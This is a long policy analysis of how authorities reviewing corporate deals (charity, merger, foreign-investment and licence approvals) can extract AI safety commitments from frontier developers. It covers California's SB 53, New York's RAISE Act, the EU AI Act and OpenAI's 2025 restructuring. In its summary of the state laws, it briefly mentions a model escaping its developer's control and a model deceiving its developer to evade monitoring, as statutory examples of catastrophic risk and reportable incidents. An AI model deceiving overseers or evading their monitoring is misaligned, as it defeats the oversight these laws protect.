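# Using approval of corporate transactions to enforce AI safety obligations

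## What AI developers must do and which deals need approval

Many corporate deals need a public authority's permission, or at least its non-objection, before the parties can safely complete them. Competition agencies review large mergers, security officials review foreign purchases of sensitive businesses, and state attorneys general review transfers of charities' assets to commercial companies. An authority with doubts about a deal will often let it proceed in exchange for promises. When a company that trains advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models merges, restructures or raises money, an authority reviewing the deal can obtain promises about how the company tests, protects and releases its models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did this with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2025.

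How much such a promise adds depends on what general law already requires of the company. Until recently it required very little, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models.

### Duties that apply without a deal

A frontier AI safety obligation is a legal duty on the developer of a highly capable general-purpose model to find, reduce or disclose the risk that the model contributes to severe harm. California imposes such duties through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul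 signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, with effect from 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027.

The California and New York laws cover the same companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties fall on this group. The New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements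 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Because the revenue of affiliates counts, a small laboratory can become a large frontier developer by selling itself to a big company, and no authority has to approve the sale for that to happen.

Both laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The New York law does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

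A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document that describes how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, responds to them, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish a much less detailed report, with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' requirements on frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

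The states differ more on what a developer must tell the government. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the New York text, theft of model weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury, which excludes most conceivable thefts. Developers have fifteen days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services and seventy-two hours to report to a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also send that office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. ZwillGen notes that California forbids frontier developers to silence employees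 who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities endanger the public. New York's Act has no such protection.

The penalties are small. A large developer in California faces up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first version of the RAISE Act set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, before the amendment lowered them. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. In the text that the New York State Senate publishes, the Act's main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking that fine. Private parties cannot sue under the Act.

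A more basic limit is that both laws let the developer decide how safe a model must be. Neither sets a level of risk above which a company must hold back a model. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, but arguably a developer could comply by describing very modest use. Breaking the framework is a violation, so a written commitment to delay a dangerous release would have legal force. But the developer may also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. New York's legislators acknowledged in their findings that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. One of them, Anthropic, supported SB 53, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. For these companies, the laws mostly turn an existing practice into a duty, which is still useful because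 a company under commercial pressure can no longer quietly drop it.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to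 fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, a power with no equivalent in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The American laws are too new to judge by results. New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Hochul added that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). California must produce annual summaries of reported incidents from January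 2027, according to a California Legislature bill analysis, and New York must do the same from a year later.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act, despite several attempts to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, a defeat for the technology industry (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace a law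 like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

None of these measures repeals a state law, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to do so. The measures may still have an effect. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to that decision.

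Congress could block state AI rules, which the executive branch cannot do. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would block state rules for three years. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the draft with the state laws. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July text would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. In their place, large developers would undergo a yearly independent audit and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a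 model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that replaces the ban with a minimum standard, so the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. She has not yet released the full text. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, which probably makes the softer version more likely to advance.

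The July bill would have preserved state laws of general application, presumably including charity law, so a promise that an attorney general obtained while reviewing a deal under that law would have a good chance of surviving. But a developer could argue that by requiring outside audits as a condition of approving a restructuring, a state has indirectly imposed an audit obligation, and it is not obvious how a court would decide.

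### How a transaction gate works

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all create *standing obligations*, which bind a developer whether or not it is doing a deal. A *transaction gate* is a legal point at which a deal needs a public authority's approval or non-objection, or risks being undone without it. The gate has five steps. The first is the trigger, the fact that brings the deal within an authority's reach. If a cloud-computing company agreed to buy a frontier developer, the trigger might be the price, the buyer's nationality or the presence of charitable assets. Some authorities also have a *call-in power*, which lets them review a deal that the parties did not have to notify them about.

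The second step is review, in which the authority demands documents, questions the parties and applies a legal test already set by statute or the courts. The deal usually can't close until the review ends. Financing offers expire and key staff leave during the delay, which gives the authority much of its bargaining power. The third step is the *condition*, a promise the company makes, or a duty the authority imposes, in exchange for approval. A condition needs a *nexus*, a connection to the harm that the authority has the power to prevent. After the deal closes, the authority's own staff or an outside monitor paid by the company checks that the company is meeting the conditions. The last step is a sanction if the company breaks them, such as a fine, a court order or a forced sale. Weakness at any one step can make the whole process worthless, for example if nobody checks whether the company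 keeps a well-drafted promise.

Conditions come in two kinds. A *structural* condition is a one-time change to ownership, assets or governance. In the example, the cloud company might have to sell its own AI laboratory before it buys the other one, and the authority can quickly confirm the sale. A *behavioural* condition is a continuing duty about conduct. The merged company might promise that for five years it will let an independent evaluator test every new model before release. Someone then has to check, for each model, that the evaluator had proper access and enough time. Most of what people mean by AI safety is conduct of this second kind, which is a problem because enforcement then depends entirely on monitoring.

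Unlike a standing obligation, an approval requirement applies to developers only when they do certain deals, so two developers with equally dangerous models may face very different demands because only one of them needs approval. The authority's leverage also peaks just before a deal closes and falls sharply afterwards. But the approval process can produce commitments that no legislature has enacted, written for one company and accepted by it. A developer normally needs the authority's consent to change a condition of approval, whereas it can rewrite its own framework under the RAISE Act.

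The table describes the US versions of the five gates. Britain, the EU and China have their own versions of several, sometimes with different tests.

| Gate | Authority | Legal test | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity law | State attorney general | Do charitable assets stay devoted to their purpose, and does the charity receive fair value? | Lawsuit to block or undo the transfer, or to remove directors |
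| Stock market listing | Securities and Exchange Commission | Does the offering document tell investors the material facts? | Order stopping the sale of shares; liability for false statements |
| Merger | Federal Trade Commission or Justice Department | May the deal substantially lessen competition? | Court order to block or unwind the deal; daily fines for closing without a required notice |
| Foreign investment | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), and ultimately the president | Does the deal threaten to impair national security? | Presidential order to stop the deal or sell the business; fines for breaking security conditions |
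| Licence | The agency that licenses the activity, such as the Federal Communications Commission for broadcasters | Does the new owner meet the statute's standard of fitness or public interest? | Refusal of the transfer, a fine or loss of the licence |

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires AI developers to hold a licence of this kind. New York comes closest. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not operate in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew when a model changes owner. But the provision does not expressly allow the office to reject a complete statement.

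None of the five tests mentions AI safety. An authority that wants a safety promise has to justify it through charitable purpose, investor information, competition, national security or the terms of a licence, and some of these are only weakly connected to safety. This raises the question of whether the five approvals can make a developer safer or only change its paperwork. An approval makes a developer safer if one of its conditions leads the company to run a safety test it would have skipped, fix a fault it would have tolerated or hold back a model it would have released. A new committee or a longer report counts only to the extent that it leads to one of these changes.

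## What a regulator can demand in exchange for approval

A company will accept a safety condition if refusing would harm it more than accepting. The harm from refusing depends on how likely the authority is to win a legal dispute and how long the dispute would last, and the delay can matter more than who would win.

### What a company will give up to avoid a fight

Suppose that a deal is worth V to a company and that each month of delay costs it d. If the company rejects a condition, it has to contest the authority's position for m months, in court or before the authority itself. The authority then wins with probability q, in which case the deal dies and is worth nothing. With probability 1 − q the company wins and completes a deal that delay has made less valuable, worth V − dm. On average, fighting is therefore worth (1 − q)(V − dm). Accepting a condition that costs C is worth V − C, with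 no delay. The company does better by accepting whenever

C < V − (1 − q)(V − dm).

The right-hand side expands to qV + (1 − q)dm. The first term reflects the risk of losing the deal, and the second reflects the cost of winning it late.

In an illustrative case, a deal is worth $10 billion to a company, delay costs $100 million a month, and a legal contest would last twelve months. If the authority has a 20 percent chance of winning, fighting has an expected value of 0.8 × $8.8 billion, or $7.04 billion, so the company will accept any condition that costs less than about $2.96 billion. If the authority's chance is only 2 percent, fighting is worth about $8.62 billion and the limit falls to about $1.38 billion, of which about $1.18 billion comes from delay. The authority's chance of winning is a tenth of what it was, but the limit has fallen by only a little more than half. Even with no chance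 of winning, an authority that could make the company wait a year could impose conditions costing up to $1.2 billion.

The formula treats delay as reducing the value of a completed deal. If the company has to pay lawyers, lenders and restless staff even when it loses, the two limits rise slightly, to $3.2 billion and $1.4 billion.

The parties may settle well below these upper limits. A company will offer less if it thinks the authority would rather settle than spend a year on a case it will probably lose. The authority also has to guess V and d, which the company knows. Garrod, Lyons and Medvedev modelled this kind of bargaining in European merger control, where merging firms can offer remedies during a short first phase and face a much longer investigation if they and the European Commission fail to agree. They analysed ten years of settlements and confirmed that delay costs and uncertainty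 about what the Commission will find both matter. The results were also consistent with their prediction that delay has no systematic relation to how harmful the merger is. If the same holds for AI deals, a quick settlement does not indicate that the developer's models are low-risk.

The company usually knows more than the regulator about the harm as well. *Settlement in Merger Cases* (Chopard, Cortade and Cosnita, 2008) assumes in its model that merging firms and the competition agency have different information about a merger's true effect on competition. An AI developer similarly knows more than any authority about how dangerous its unreleased models are.

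The formula also leaves out deadlines. Almost every deal lets the parties walk away after a set date, partly because their financing has a time limit, as the communications lawyer Dennis Corbett (2023) explains in *Broadcast Deal Parties, Beware In-House FCC Hearings*. If the contest would outlast that date, fighting is worth nothing, and the company in the example would accept any condition that cost less than the full $10 billion, however weak the authority's legal case.

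The investment firm Standard General ran into this problem when it tried to buy the television broadcaster Tegna for $5.4 billion. In February 2023 a bureau of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sent the deal to a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who takes evidence much as a court does. The financing was due to expire on 22 May. Standard General appealed, but the court dismissed the appeal because the FCC had not yet made a final decision, according to StreamTV Insider's *Court rejects Standard General's initial appeal against FCC over Tegna deal*. In April the firm asked the court to make the FCC decide by the end of the month, but the court refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Declines to Speed Standard General-Tegna Deal at FCC* (2023). The merger agreement ended on 22 May, according to a later FCC order (2023).

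The formula gives the most that a company would concede, but an authority that dislikes a deal may not want to bargain at all. When the FCC delayed approval of Standard General's Tegna deal, the firm's managing partner, Soo Kim, complained in TV Technology's *Standard General Lashes Out at FCC for Delaying Tegna Deal Approval* that "a decision delayed is a decision denied." The firm had already volunteered to invest in local news and preserve newsroom jobs, but the offer did not save the deal.

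Authorities differ in how easily they can impose delay. The FCC can block a merger without going to court, by withholding its approval of licence transfers, whereas the Justice Department has to sue. The D.C. Circuit drew this contrast in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. FCC* (2020). A company that settles with one authority may still have to fight another. In March 2026 the FCC and the Justice Department declined to block the broadcaster Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna. Eight state attorneys general and the television provider DirecTV sued anyway, and eight days after the deal closed a federal judge ordered the companies to stop integrating for fourteen days (Elmer, Rosenblum and colleagues, *State AGs as Independent Enforcers*, 2026). A company that expects further challenges will concede less for any single approval.

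### Why leverage falls at closing

After closing, the company already has the benefit of the deal and the authority can no longer make it wait. To enforce a condition, the authority has to discover a breach and then punish it. Suppose again that a company saves $200 million a year by breaking a condition. If the authority has a 30 percent chance of detecting the breach and then a 50 percent chance of successfully enforcing a penalty, the company has a 15 percent chance of paying. Breaking the condition stops being profitable only if the penalty is above about $1.33 billion for each year of breach ($200 million divided by 0.15).

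Few penalties in AI law come near that figure. The RAISE Act's maximum fine of $3 million for a repeat violation would have an expected cost of $450,000 in this example. Better monitoring reduces the penalty needed. If an evaluator working inside the company raised the chance of detection to 90 percent, a penalty of about $444 million would be enough.

Weak enforcement also affects the bargaining before a deal closes. A company that intends to keep its promise considers the full cost of compliance, while one that intends to break it considers only the expected penalty and can agree to almost any condition if that penalty is small. A company that readily accepts a strict condition may therefore be doing so because it expects that nobody will check.

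Some pressure on a company remains after its deal closes. Aquila and Yuh, who advise companies on mergers at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, write in *The Regulatory Minefield* (2026) that concessions in one deal often shape what regulators expect in the next, and that regulators have the most leverage in industries where companies often need approvals. A developer that expects to need the same authority's consent again next year has more reason to keep its word than a nonprofit that restructures once and never needs approval again.

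### Statutory purpose, nexus and reasons

A condition can be unlawful even if the authority has the bargaining power to obtain it. In the earlier example, a developer promises that for five years it will let an independent evaluator test every new model before release. Suppose the evaluator gets thirty days with each model and reports to the authority, but the developer still decides whether to release it. Neither California nor New York law requires this much. Whether an authority could lawfully demand it depends on several separate rules.

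An agency has only the powers its statute gives it, but a cable merger shows how far an agency can stretch them. In 2016 the FCC let Charter, Time Warner Cable and Bright House combine into New Charter, on conditions that filled 24 pages. For seven years New Charter could not impose data caps or charge content providers such as Netflix for access to its internet subscribers. It also had to offer discounted internet service to at least 525,000 low-income households and extend its network to two million more locations. The FCC had leverage because the companies needed its approval to transfer various licences, but cable companies had never needed those licences to provide broadband.

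Several customers and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns for limited government, challenged four of the conditions. They objected that the statutes required the FCC to review individual licences, but it had reviewed the whole merger and regulated a service that the licences did not cover. The D.C. Circuit struck down the two conditions that the customers had standing (a sufficient personal stake) to challenge. It called the objections "troubling" but did not rule on them, because the FCC had declined to defend the conditions on their merits. The court's criticisms therefore do not bind later courts, though they give a fair idea of how some judges would approach a similar case.

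By this standard, some authorities could justify the evaluation demand much more easily than others. CFIUS could argue that a model able to help with a biological weapon threatens national security. An attorney general could rely on a charity's stated purpose if that purpose includes developing AI safely. A competition agency would struggle to justify the demand, since an untested model is no more likely to raise prices or weaken rivals than a tested one. The Securities and Exchange Commission could ask a company to tell investors how it tests its models, but requiring it to hire an evaluator would go beyond disclosure. If the FCC made this demand in a broadcasting merger, the demand would have the same flaw as the broadband conditions.

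Even if safety falls within the authority's purpose, the condition must also relate to the deal. FCC Commissioner Michael O'Rielly, who voted for the cable merger but against its conditions, argued that a merger condition must address a problem the merger causes. The FCC had conceded that discounted service for poor households was "not a transaction-specific benefit". A developer could make the same objection to a condition requiring outside evaluation, because its models would be just as dangerous without the deal.

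To justify requiring outside evaluation, the authority would need to identify something that the deal changes. A foreign investor might gain access to model weights. A merger might put a careful laboratory under a parent company that releases models faster, or new shareholders might press a nonprofit's subsidiary to shorten its testing. In each case, the evaluation would address a risk that the deal creates or increases. The link between the requirement and the deal is weakest when the authority's reasons would apply equally to every developer, because those are the usual reasons for a general law.

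A federal agency also has to give reasons. Courts can set aside a decision as arbitrary if the agency fails to connect its evidence to the result. To justify the evaluation demand, the agency would need evidence that outside testers find dangers that a developer's own staff miss, and some explanation of why thirty days is long enough but not longer than necessary. It would also need future leaders willing to defend those reasons. By the time the cable case reached the court, the FCC's chairman was Ajit Pai, who had voted against the merger and criticised its conditions. A state attorney general who settles with a charity usually signs an agreement instead of issuing a reasoned order, so the requirement to give reasons constrains attorneys general less.

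### Constitutional limits

The US Supreme Court has developed its strictest version of the nexus requirement in cases about building permits. In these cases it applies the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, under which the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. The right here is the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of compensation when the government takes private property. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), a Californian had to pay $23,420 towards road improvements to get a permit to put a small prefabricated house on his land. The county had taken the amount from a fee schedule without estimating how much traffic his house would cause.

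The Court applied a test from two older cases, *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994). A permit condition must have an "essential nexus" to the government's interest in regulating land use. It must also have "rough proportionality" to the effects of the development, so the government cannot make the owner give up more than is necessary to offset them. To show why these limits matter, the Court imagined a planning commission that grants a permit only if the owner lets it hold its annual holiday party in her backyard. She will probably agree if the permit's value to her outweighs the inconvenience, which is the same calculation as in the bargaining formula. The Court treats her agreement as a sign of the government's power over her rather than as proof that the demand was fair.

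In *Sheetz*, the lower courts had exempted the fee because a legislative body had set it for a whole class of owners. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that exemption, but did not decide whether a fee for a whole class must be tailored as specifically as a condition on one project. The ruling therefore gives some protection against the argument that a standard condition is exempt from scrutiny just because legislators wrote it.

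These cases concern land, and courts are unlikely to apply the full test to the approval of an AI deal. A duty to let someone test a model looks more like a restriction on use than a seizure of property. But when the D.C. Circuit criticised the cable conditions, it used *Nollan*'s description of unrelated conditions as "an out-and-out plan of extortion", so courts may follow the reasoning in these cases even where they don't apply the full test. A regulator could easily defend thirty days of supervised access as proportionate, but would find it much harder to defend requiring the developer to give the government a permanent copy of its model weights, which is much closer to taking property.

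Due process, the right to fair procedure before the government takes away property, matters most in national security reviews. In the leading case, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (D.C. Circuit, 2014), Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon, near a US Navy site. CFIUS restricted its access to the sites, and President Obama then ordered it to sell. By statute, courts cannot review the president's judgement that a deal threatens security, but the court held that it could review the procedure and that Ralls had not received a fair procedure. *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, summarises the court's view that the government should have notified Ralls of the official action, shown it the unclassified evidence behind the decision and given it a chance to answer.

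If the president blocked or unwound a deal because a developer had refused outside evaluation, the developer could use *Ralls* to ask for the unclassified evidence that its models were dangerous and to dispute it. It could not ask a judge to decide whether the evidence justified the order, and it would have no right to see classified test results, which might be the most important evidence. Ralls had already completed its purchase, and the D.C. Circuit relied on its full ownership of the companies. A developer still waiting to close might have a weaker claim, which gives the authority another reason to act before closing.

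The First Amendment limits what an authority can do about speech. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, a 2024 U.S. Supreme Court case, the gun-rights group said that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. Vullo allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she was less interested in pursuing their unrelated infractions if they stopped insuring gun groups. Three insurance firms later signed consent decrees (settlements with the force of an order), agreeing to pay multimillion-dollar fines and to stop providing insurance programmes that the group endorsed, even lawful ones.

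The Court held unanimously that the allegations, if true, described a violation. An official breaks the rule if a reasonable person would understand her conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. It did not matter whether the insurers saw Vullo's proposal as a threat or an inducement. The fact that some of the insurance was illegal did not protect her either. The ruling bears directly on deal approval, in which an authority offers a benefit and everyone understands what will happen if the company declines. It was narrow, though, and Bloomberg Law's *Financial Regulators See Win in High Court's Narrow NRA Ruling* (2024) reports that it left regulators wide latitude.

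A requirement for outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities would probably survive a challenge based on *Vullo*, because testing whether a model helps users build a weapon or break into a power grid does not target anyone's opinions. The legal risk rises sharply if the evaluator also scores the model for political bias, or if officials hint at faster approval in return for the company's chatbot no longer criticising the government. New York's new AI office is part of the department that Vullo once ran, so its staff have a particular reason to know the case.

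### Who can sue after the company agrees

Accepting a condition does not always end a company's right to challenge it. The landowner in *Sheetz* paid the fee under protest, took the permit and then sued. In *Ralls* the court rejected the government's argument that the company had given up its rights by not seeking approval before its purchase. But neither challenger had signed a settlement. A developer that negotiates conditions with lawyers present, describes them as voluntary and promises not to contest them would be in a much weaker position. It could argue that it had no real choice. The D.C. Circuit showed some sympathy for that view when it wondered whether such commitments are "truly voluntary" with a $100 billion merger at stake.

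In practice a company may prefer not to sue. New Charter never challenged its conditions, although it apparently could have, according to the dissenting judge, David Sentelle. A lawsuit would have antagonised an agency whose approval the company might need again.

But a company's consent does not bind its customers. Three New Charter subscribers showed that their monthly bills had risen soon after the merger, in one case from $51 to $71. An economist testified that a company that cannot charge content providers has less reason to keep prices low for subscribers. The court accepted that the ban on charging content providers and the discount programme had probably raised prices, and it let the customers challenge both. It rejected their claim about a possible decline in service as too abstract. In *Vullo*, the insurers had settled, and the suit also came from an outsider, the gun-rights group.

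A developer's customers could try the same argument against a condition requiring outside evaluation. They would need evidence that its cost had raised their subscription prices, but the court said that even a small financial injury is enough. A complaint that testing delays the release of better models would probably fail, because it resembles the claim about worse service. The authority therefore cannot assume that a company's promise to accept a condition protects it from legal challenge.

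The customers failed to overturn the requirement to extend the network because New Charter had already built much of the infrastructure by the time of the ruling. It could not recover the money, so cancelling the condition would not have lowered anyone's bill. An authority can protect a safety condition in a similar way by having the company do as much as possible early, for example by requiring the first outside evaluation before the deal closes.

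### The dispute over regulation by deal

Some critics object to the whole practice, even when each condition is lawful. Randolph May, who runs the free-market think tank Free State Foundation, calls it "regulation by condition". *Involuntary Volunteers at the FCC* (May, 2020) describes the merger of the telephone companies SBC and Ameritech, which the FCC approved after fourteen months with thirty "volunteered" conditions. One condition required the merged company to introduce advanced services faster in low-income areas, a duty that no statute or FCC rule imposed and that its competitors did not have. May argues that an agency that wants such duties should propose a rule for the whole industry, though he does not say that they are always bad policy.

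Rulemaking has advantages over private bargaining, because an agency has to publish its proposal, consider comments and apply the final rule to everyone in the same position. The FCC received almost 170,000 online comments on the cable merger, but according to Pai, the conditions came from closed-door negotiations between the companies and the chairman's office. May wants Congress to limit the FCC's merger reviews to whether the new company will comply with existing law. If every authority were limited in this way, none could demand an outside evaluation that the law didn't already require.

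For a regulator, deal review has advantages over rulemaking. Aquila and Yuh point out that rulemaking has become slow and open to legal challenge, while an authority reviewing a deal can act at once and address one company's circumstances. This flexibility is valuable in AI because developers differ. One may need outside testing for biological risks, while another mainly needs better protection for its model weights. A general rule that covers both must either be vague or impose duties that one of them does not need.

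The claim that deal review is faster than legislation is less convincing. The cable companies applied in June 2015 and received approval more than ten months later, in May 2016. SBC and Ameritech waited longer. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about nine months after the governor signed the final version, though legislators had spent many more months negotiating it. Deal review is faster mainly when the legislature cannot agree, and the regulator is then imposing something that elected representatives have so far declined to require.

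The strongest reason for caution is that whoever holds office can use the same power for their own aims. In 2016 the FCC used merger approval to obtain cheap broadband for poor households, and in 2025 it used approval of telecommunications deals to make companies end diversity programmes. Aquila and Yuh expect that similar conditions could be applied to AI oversight, but do not say whether they would require more oversight or less. An authority that can make a developer add a safety test may also be able to make the developer drop one, perhaps by arguing that the test makes the model politically biased or less useful.

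Tying a condition to an existing duty reduces this danger. California law requires a large frontier developer to follow its own published framework but does not require an outsider to check that it does. An attorney general who demanded an outside evaluation of compliance would be adding a way to enforce a standard that the legislature chose and that also applies to the developer's competitors. May would probably still object to the extra burden on one company. But the demand would be easier to defend in court than a safety standard invented for the deal, and harder for a later official to call arbitrary.

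## The OpenAI restructuring of 2025 and its safety conditions

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had an unusually good legal basis for asking OpenAI for safety commitments. The company grew out of a charity whose purpose includes developing AI safely, and both officials had a duty to protect that purpose. In October 2025 they let OpenAI restructure in exchange for about twenty promises. Just under thirteen months later, California sued the company over a serious safety failure. The caption of its complaint cites laws that apply to businesses whether or not they have made a deal with the state.

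### Why charity law gave two states a say

OpenAI, Inc. is a nonprofit that its founders registered in Delaware in 2015 and ran from California. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 the nonprofit launched a commercial subsidiary to finance this mission, with a cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit's control of the subsidiary and its share of the profits were both valuable assets of the charity.

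A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors sell its assets too cheaply or abandon its purpose, so state attorneys general do that job. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The authority of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, comes from a state statute on charitable trusts, which also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. In their *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets to private profit and urged Bonta to use this authority.

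Charity law also linked the deal to a safety condition. The nonprofit's mission includes the safe development and distribution of AGI, so a restructuring that let investors' interests override safety would prevent the charity from fulfilling part of its purpose.

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta could each have sued to stop the restructuring, though neither issues licences for such deals. OpenAI wanted an assurance that they would not sue. Jennings gave hers in a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta gave his in a signed memorandum.

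No statute specified what conditions the attorneys general should request. In 2025, California Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced AB 501, a bill intended to stop conversions like OpenAI's. In April, amendments replaced its text with provisions about liens on aircraft, so the matter stayed with the attorneys general.

### How the plan changed during the review

Bonta's office spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's initial plan and then its revised one, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal.

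In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the conversion, compares this plan with the final result in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The campaign's reports come from staff of two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. According to the statement, the December plan would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would also have lost nearly all their oversight, because they can oversee the company only through the nonprofit.

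In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. That is plausible, but officials have an interest in taking credit, and OpenAI was also facing a public campaign and a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders. In a letter to Bonta later that month, OpenAI presented its changing structure as a way to pursue its mission despite intense competition from for-profit companies.

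The nonprofit's financial terms also improved. Early in 2025, the press reported that it would get a stake worth about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company. It ended up with 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain points out that this warrant could bias the nonprofit towards speed, even though it may have to delay a profitable model.

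The attorneys general preserved a great deal compared with the December plan, but less than the earlier structure had provided. The public lost the cap on investors' profits, and the nonprofit lost its right to govern future AGI. OpenAI's mission used to come before profit in every decision, and now it does so only on safety and security.

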